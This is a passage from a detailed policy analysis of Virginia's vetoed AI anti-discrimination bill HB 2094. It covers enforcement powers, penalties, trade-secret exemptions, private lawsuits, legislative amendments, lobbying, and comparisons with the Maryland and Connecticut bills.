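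Even this narrower power was more than the office has under Virginia's main civil-rights laws. *AG Jones seeks new powers to investigate discrimination, voting rights violations* (Schmidt, 2026) reported that Attorney General Jay Jones wants to issue civil investigative demands under the Human Rights Act and the state's fair housing law. His office can currently request documents and hold voluntary interviews, but investigations can take longer when people refuse to cooperate. Democratic lawmakers plan to sponsor the change in the 2027 session.

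Jones's request counts partly against the critics of HB 2094, because the bill would have let his office compel evidence about discriminatory AI systems from July 2026, through a procedure Virginia already uses in antitrust cases. But the request also shows how much a law with a single public enforcer depends on that enforcer's ability to get information.

Before suing, the attorney general had to consult the company on whether it could cure the violation. If it could, the attorney general was allowed but not required to give it 45 days to do so. A separate clause gave companies a defence if they found and fixed their own violations.

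| | Cure offered by the attorney general | Defence for self-corrected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the 45 days | When the company receives a notice of violation | When the company discovers the violation |
| Attorney general's discretion | Can refuse to offer it | None, if the company proves the conditions |
| Main conditions | The attorney general considers factors such as the number of violations and the likelihood of public injury | The company notifies the attorney general, shows that it has mitigated any harm, and otherwise complies with the bill |

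Consumer Reports wanted to eliminate the cure provision, arguing that it created "perverse incentives" and that attorneys general can already drop a case. But because the offer to cure was discretionary, a company could not safely ignore the law and count on fixing violations after getting caught. The mandatory consultation would have slowed enforcement somewhat.

The self-correction defence limited the attorney general more, and the letter did not discuss it separately. The introduced bill allowed it only for violations a company found through "red-teaming", or adversarial testing of its own system. The enrolled bill added "or other method", which might have included reading an applicant's complaint. The Richmond employer would have had difficulty proving that it had mitigated the harm once it had given the jobs to other people.

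An ordinary violation carried a penalty of up to $1,000, plus legal fees and costs, and a wilful violation carried a penalty of $1,000 to $10,000. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* did not make this distinction in its summary and gave the maximum as $10,000 per violation, whereas Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025) correctly applied that figure to wilful violations. Colorado's maximum was $20,000, or $50,000 for a violation against an elderly person.

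Each violation counted separately, but the bill did not specify whether one careless use of a system was one violation or one for each person affected. If a court treated the 80 rejected women as 80 violations, the Richmond employer could have owed up to $80,000, or between $80,000 and $800,000 if it had acted wilfully. If the court counted a single failure of care, the maximum would have been $1,000. The court could also have ordered the employer to stop. The penalties would have gone to the state's Literary Fund rather than to the applicants.

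### Trade secrets and confidential information

The bill would have let companies withhold some of the information it otherwise required them to disclose. As introduced, it exempted developers from disclosing trade secrets. By 27 January, the House committee's text also exempted information that "could create a security risk" and "other confidential or proprietary information". Consumer Reports objected on 11 February that these last categories were poorly defined and that companies would abuse them.

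The Senate committee's draft of the following day limited the exemption for confidential or proprietary information to information "protected under state or federal law", and the enrolled bill kept that qualifier. This resolves much of the complaint, because a company could no longer exempt a document just by labeling it confidential. In a later statement, EPIC overlooked the change and described the exemption as covering information that "companies decide" is confidential or proprietary.

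The qualifier does not clearly apply to security risks, so a company might have relied on its own judgement about them. A company that withheld information would also have had to tell the intended recipient why, but the recipient would have had trouble checking those reasons without seeing the information.

Companies could have withheld trade secrets from the attorney general too. When answering a civil investigative demand, they could have chosen to "redact or omit" trade secrets and information that the law protects from disclosure, as long as they declared any reliance on trade secrecy. EPIC and the CFA correctly told senators this, but they also said companies could withhold anything they believed might create a security risk. The clause on investigative demands has no such exception, although if a document already left out security details, the attorney general would have received it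 without them.

In the Richmond case, the vendor could probably have claimed its scoring formula as a trade secret. The attorney general might still have shown from the employer's records that the software favoured men, but would have struggled to find out that career gaps were the reason. Consumer Reports argued that the attorney general's office "is not a competitive threat to companies". The bill strengthens this argument, because Virginia's freedom of information law would not have applied to anything companies gave the office. A vendor might still have worried about leaks or disclosure in court, but legislators could have required confidentiality without letting the vendor hide the formula from the only enforcer.

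### The right to sue

A private right of action lets a harmed person sue under a statute without waiting for the government. EPIC and the CFA asked for one, calling it "a traditional remedy" in consumer protection law. Consumer Reports did not ask for one and concentrated on strengthening the attorney general's enforcement.

The case for private lawsuits is that one public office cannot pursue every violation and may have other priorities. A rejected applicant has a direct reason to act, and a successful lawsuit can compensate her, which HB 2094's penalties would not have done. She would still need to know the software existed, so a right to sue would not have made up for a missing notice.

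The usual objection is cost, especially for small firms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Virginia legislators that many small businesses worried about litigation and compliance costs, and that the bill gave too little relief to those acting in good faith. It raised this objection even though the introduced bill already ruled out private lawsuits. Allowing them would have added to the worry, since companies might have paid to settle weak claims about unclear phrases such as "meaningful consideration". Court rulings could eventually have clarified those phrases, but only after the parties had paid for litigation.

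A right to sue would have mattered most for notices, explanations and appeals. People could already sue over many kinds of discrimination, but older laws did not give them these procedural rights. Legislators could have let consumers sue to enforce only these rights and left the vaguer duty of care to the attorney general.

After the bill passed, EPIC wrote that it "restricts individuals' rights to sue companies that discriminate against them". This is misleading. The bill provided that nothing in it would create a private cause of action, but the preserving clause left existing ones intact. After 1 July 2026, the woman in Richmond could still have sued her prospective employer under federal employment law, though not for breaching HB 2094.

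## The amendments, the veto and whether a weak law was better than none

The clauses that advocates attacked hardest were in HB 2094 from the beginning. The text Maldonado filed on 7 January 2025 restricted high-risk systems to those "specifically intended" for consequential decisions, and it included the "principal basis" test, the four carve-outs and the exclusion of people acting in an employment context. Later drafts kept all of these provisions but made the "principal basis" test less clear. The introduced text defined a substantial factor as one that *is* the principal basis for a decision, but by 12 February the definition had changed to a factor that *uses* the principal basis.

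Legislators changed much of the rest. The table compares three of the Virginia General Assembly's texts of the bill. The Senate committee's version matches the enrolled bill on every point shown.

| Provision | Introduced, 7 January | House committee, 27 January | Senate committee, 12 February, and enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about "cost or terms" | Covered | Not listed | Not listed |
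| Developer's account of its data | How it governed training data and examined sources for bias | A high-level summary of bias checks on data sources | None |
| Developer's duty of care | None | All foreseeable risks of discrimination | Only risks from "intended and contracted uses" |
| What a developer could withhold | Trade secrets and legally protected information | Also security risks and anything confidential or proprietary | Trade secrets, security risks and legally protected information |
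| Impact assessment for a significant update | Up to 90 days after release | Before release | Before use in a consequential decision |
| Independent audits | None | A condition of the deployer's presumption of reasonable care | None |

The House replaced the version in the middle column with the Appropriations Committee's substitute, and Plural Policy's bill history shows that it also added floor amendments by Maldonado. Either chamber may therefore have removed the audits and the data summary.

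### What the amendments took out and put in

Removing "cost or terms" was probably the biggest loss for consumers. If tenant-screening software gave an applicant a low score and the property company demanded three months' rent as a deposit instead of rejecting her, the introduced text would have covered that decision. Under the enrolled text, she would have had to argue that the deposit amounted to a denial of housing. A court told to read consumer protections broadly might have agreed if the sum was prohibitive, but it would have been unlikely to see a denial if software had added half a point to the interest rate on a loan. Gedye argued in Consumer Reports' *SB 936* (2025), a letter to Maryland senators about a similar bill, that price can matter as much to a consumer as a refusal.

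The enrolled bill no longer required the Richmond employer's vendor to explain how it had checked its training data for risks of discrimination, though the vendor still had to disclose risks it knew about or could reasonably foresee. If the vendor had trained its software on the records of a mostly male workforce, that explanation might have warned the employer before any woman applied.

The amendments expanded the secrecy exemption less than they first appear to. A general clause in the introduced bill already let companies withhold anything that state or federal law protects from disclosure. After the Senate committee narrowed the wording on confidential information, the main addition that remained was the exemption for security risks.

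The amendments also widened the exemption for banks. The introduced bill exempted a bank only if its regulator's rules on AI were at least as strict as the bill and required regular audits for compliance with anti-discrimination law. By 27 January, legislators had removed both conditions and added an exemption for telehealth providers. The introduced bill also placed duties on distributors, including withdrawing a system from the market if they had reason to think it broke the law. The enrolled bill had no such rule.

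Other amendments helped consumers. They gave developers a duty of care, though a narrower one than the House committee had approved. The new timing of impact assessments was a clear improvement, because the first draft would have let a landlord use updated software for up to three months before assessing it. But the drafters then deleted the definition of "significant update", which left companies some room to argue about when they had to do an assessment. The notice to consumers also became much more detailed.

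Amendments also added the two clauses that best address the critics' objections: an instruction to read consumer protections broadly and a guarantee that people could still sue on older legal grounds. Both first appear in the House committee's January text. The legislative process therefore both strengthened and weakened the bill, but it barely changed the definition of high-risk systems. Most of the gains would not have helped anyone whose landlord or lender used a system outside that definition.

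### Whether industry wrote the exemptions

The evidence on companies' role in HB 2094 concerns lobbying for clauses and accepting those already in the bill. Neither the printed versions of the bill, which name Maldonado and the committees, nor the legislative history shows that a company wrote any of the exemptions.

Much of the bill's text draws on earlier public documents. MultiState's *Virginia Moves Legislative Framework for High-Risk AI Systems* counted 17 bills of this type in ten states and traced them to Colorado's S.B. 205 and Connecticut's S.B. 2, both from 2024. Maldonado also had an earlier bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* (2024), which reached a House committee in February of that year. The carve-outs may come from the European Union's AI Act. EPIC's testimony on the Maryland bill, *(Maryland) S.B. 936*, said the exceptions for narrow procedural tasks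 and for improving completed human work seemed to come from that act, and considered them a bad fit for a state without Europe's strict data protection law. Even if EPIC is right, someone chose to copy those exceptions into American bills. The "principal basis" test did not come from the Colorado model, whose definition of a substantial factor had no such requirement.

The Maryland bill's printed text is dated 28 January, one day after the Virginia House committee approved its substitute. Yet it contains phrases that were new in that substitute, such as the requirement for a "high-level summary" of how a developer checked its data sources for bias. Somebody had probably circulated a draft of the substitute before Virginia published it. Legislators in the two states may have exchanged the draft, or a lobbyist may have given it to both.

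On the Virginia House of Delegates' comments page, the Electronic Transactions Association, which represents payments companies, asked legislators to remove financial services from the list of consequential decisions. Legislators kept financial services on the list, but the enrolled bill extended the exemption for banks to their "service providers", a category that was not in the January text and could include payments companies. Lobbying may have led to this change, but the change alone does not show who proposed it.

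Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia supported the amended bill, but this shows only that they accepted it. Andrews' article does not identify any clause that either had requested. Other companies remained opposed. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would harm innovation while doing little for civil rights. Its state policy director, Brianna January, added that it is often hard to tell whether discrimination comes from the training data or from the person who approves the result, and that remedies should be the same online and offline. Companies that opposed the bill could still have helped draft it, since a company may well seek an exemption from a bill it also hopes to defeat. But their opposition makes it hard to describe HB 2094 as the industry's own bill.

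### The argument for signing the bill

Maldonado replied to dissatisfied groups that every stakeholder had gained something and gone without something else. That fairly describes how legislators reach a narrow majority, but it does not address the complaint from EPIC and Consumer Reports, because a compromise can give everyone something and still leave most systems outside the law. She also told colleagues she was open to further changes, and Youngkin could have returned the bill with amendments instead of vetoing it.

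Adam Cappio, a policy analyst at the Transparency Coalition, praised the bill's broad definition of algorithmic discrimination and argued that naming the NIST and ISO standards made companies' obligations clear. He conceded that the bill might shift too much of the work from developers to deployers, but he thought the deployers' duties were reasonable in practice and wrote that "no bill is perfect". After the final vote, the coalition's Jaisimha said the group would keep working with Maldonado in the next year's session, which suggests that it saw the bill as a starting point.

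The point about standards is weaker than it looks, because NIST's framework helps an organisation manage risk but leaves it to decide how much risk to tolerate. Consumer Reports quoted the framework's statement that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and concluded that a company could accept a high risk of bias and still conform. Companies would have known which documents to prepare, but not how much discrimination was too much. The coalition also largely assumed that the bill would apply. Cappio's comments to Andrews did not address the intention test or the carve-outs, which were the critics' main objections.

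There was a better argument for signing the bill, although neither Maldonado nor the coalition is on record as making it. The bill preserved existing grounds for suing, so rejected applicants would have lost little if it had become law. They would have gained notices in the clearest cases, such as software sold to reject people automatically, and the attorney general would have had a new power to demand documents. On this view, a weak law would have done so little harm in Virginia that even a modest benefit justified it.

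### The argument for the veto

The day after the veto, EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) described the bill as "almost meaningless in practice", and Kara Williams said the group was "pleased to see it vetoed". Youngkin and the industry, by contrast, wanted the veto because they thought the bill would burden companies and stifle innovation.

"Almost meaningless" goes too far, given what the bill required in fully automated cases. It is also an awkward argument for a veto, because a law that did almost nothing would also do little harm, apart from the risk that courts would apply its standard of care to older civil-rights law. A critic could argue that legislators feel less pressure to pass a better AI law once they have passed one, but EPIC's statement did not say so.

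EPIC's stronger reason was the effect on other states, which Williams warned not to "repeat Virginia's mistakes". Many legislatures were working from similar texts, so a signed Virginia law would have given sponsors elsewhere a narrower model than Colorado's, and one that a Republican governor had approved. This fear was realistic, because Maryland had borrowed the text before Virginia's legislature finished work on it.

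### Maryland and Connecticut

Senator Katie Fry Hester introduced Maryland's S.B. 936 in early 2025. EPIC (2025) wrote after the hearing that the bill "was based on a problematic Virginia bill". The introduced text, *Consumer Protection* (Maryland General Assembly, 2025), has the same intention test, four carve-outs and exclusion of people in an employment context as HB 2094, but it lets consumers sue deployers in limited circumstances.

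EPIC supported a compromise bill in Maryland, which suggests that it did not oppose HB 2094 simply for being a compromise. It testified in favour of the Maryland bill on 27 February, but told the committee that the bill should not advance without the amendments that Hester, its sponsor, had brought to the hearing. Consumer Reports also asked for a favourable vote with the amendments. Both groups had taken the same position in Virginia, where they would have backed HB 2094 if it had been fixed, but in Maryland the sponsor offered the fixes herself.

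Her amendments followed the critics' requests closely:

- a system would count as high-risk because of what it does "when deployed", with no intention test and none of the four carve-outs;
- the law would again cover the cost and terms of housing, loans and other services;
- the duty of care and the presumptions in companies' favour would go;
- companies could no longer withhold information merely by calling it confidential, proprietary or a security risk;
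- the right to cure violations would last only one year.

EPIC called the last of these a "reasonable compromise", although it thought an unlimited right to cure would encourage companies to ignore the law. Its five objections to the introduced text did not include the exemption for insurers or the exclusion of workers, both of which it had criticised in Virginia, so it does not seem to have been demanding a perfect law. EPIC and Consumer Reports described one amendment differently. EPIC said that it removed the "best interest" exception to appeals, while Consumer Reports said that it kept the exception for risks to life or safety.

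But EPIC and Consumer Reports repeated one criticism that did not fit Maryland's bill well. They told senators that a human rubber stamp would take a company outside the law. HB 2094 required an AI output to be the principal basis for a decision and also able to alter the outcome, while the Maryland bill required only one of the two. The landlord's software, whose score can change who gets an apartment, would have met Maryland's test even if an employee had considered every score carefully. The intention test was still a serious problem, since a vendor could deny that its product was meant to replace human judgement, but Maryland had already fixed part of what was wrong with Virginia's definition.

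EPIC was more generous to two other bills that week, including Maryland's H.B. 1331, from Delegate Qi. That bill had presumptions in companies' favour, a "best interest" exception, an undefined exemption for security risks and no right for consumers to sue. EPIC (2025) asked for ten changes but still urged the committee to report the bill favourably, and praised Qi for avoiding many of the pitfalls in similar bills. H.B. 1331 did not define "substantial factor", so it had no "principal basis" test. That suggests EPIC could accept weak enforcement and generous presumptions when the definitions did not exempt companies from the start.

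Connecticut's S.B. 2 is harder to fit into this pattern. EPIC (2025) supported it on the same day as S.B. 936 while recommending four amendments: a ban on algorithmic discrimination in place of the duty of care, a private right of action, tighter definitions of "substantial factor" and "high-risk", and no exception to the right to appeal. It had made similar complaints about HB 2094. EPIC may have supported the Connecticut bill because its loopholes were smaller. Timing may also have mattered, because a group can support a bill at a hearing and hope to improve it, but Virginia's senators were days from a final vote when EPIC wrote to them. EPIC's summary of its testimony does not explain why it treated the two bills differently.

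The Maryland bill's history in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protection* (2025) ends with the notice of the February hearing, so there is no recorded vote to show whether a bill with the advocates' amendments could have passed.

### Virginia after the veto

After the veto, EPIC said it was eager to work with Virginia's lawmakers on a better bill the following year. Maldonado turned to a narrower plan focused on health care. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded Youngkin in January 2026, but WHRO (2026) reported in February that lawmakers had put off most of that session's AI bills until 2027. A spokesperson for Spanberger said the governor's office wanted AI legislation to meet workers' needs, help make Virginia the top state for business, and take account of federal actions that put broadband funding at risk.

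This counts against the hope that defeating a weak bill would soon produce a strong one. HB 2094 would have taken effect on 1 July 2026, and Virginians who applied for jobs or apartments that summer did so without the notices and appeals it would have required. The advocates' opposition did not necessarily deprive them of those rights, because Youngkin vetoed the bill for reasons the advocates rejected.

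In 2026, Colorado replaced the law on which HB 2094 was modeled. Virginia's law could have faced the same pressure if the governor had signed it. The plan to pass a weak version and improve it later works only if later amendments strengthen it, and within six weeks in early 2025, changes to HB 2094 both strengthened and weakened it.

Virginia's legislature has since asked the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), its nonpartisan research body, to study AI in state government and the private sector. WTVR's *Virginia lawmakers study AI risks and potential new regulations* (2026) reports that JLARC staff told lawmakers in May they would interview experts and look at what other states had done. JLARC's study resolution (2026) directs it to review AI legislation that other states have considered or passed, and to identify areas outside government that could need state regulation.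 Both tasks reopen questions that divided people over HB 2094, including whether to follow Colorado's definitions and whether to regulate landlords, lenders and employers at all. JLARC's *2026 Workplan* (2026) schedules the subject for the commission's meeting on 13 October.

A separate 2026 Virginia act orders a study of independent organisations that would verify AI models and applications. The legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science must report on how such a system might work and what it would cost. If the commission recommends one, it must also consider whether the state should license the verifiers. The audit condition in the House committee's January 2025 text would have gone further.
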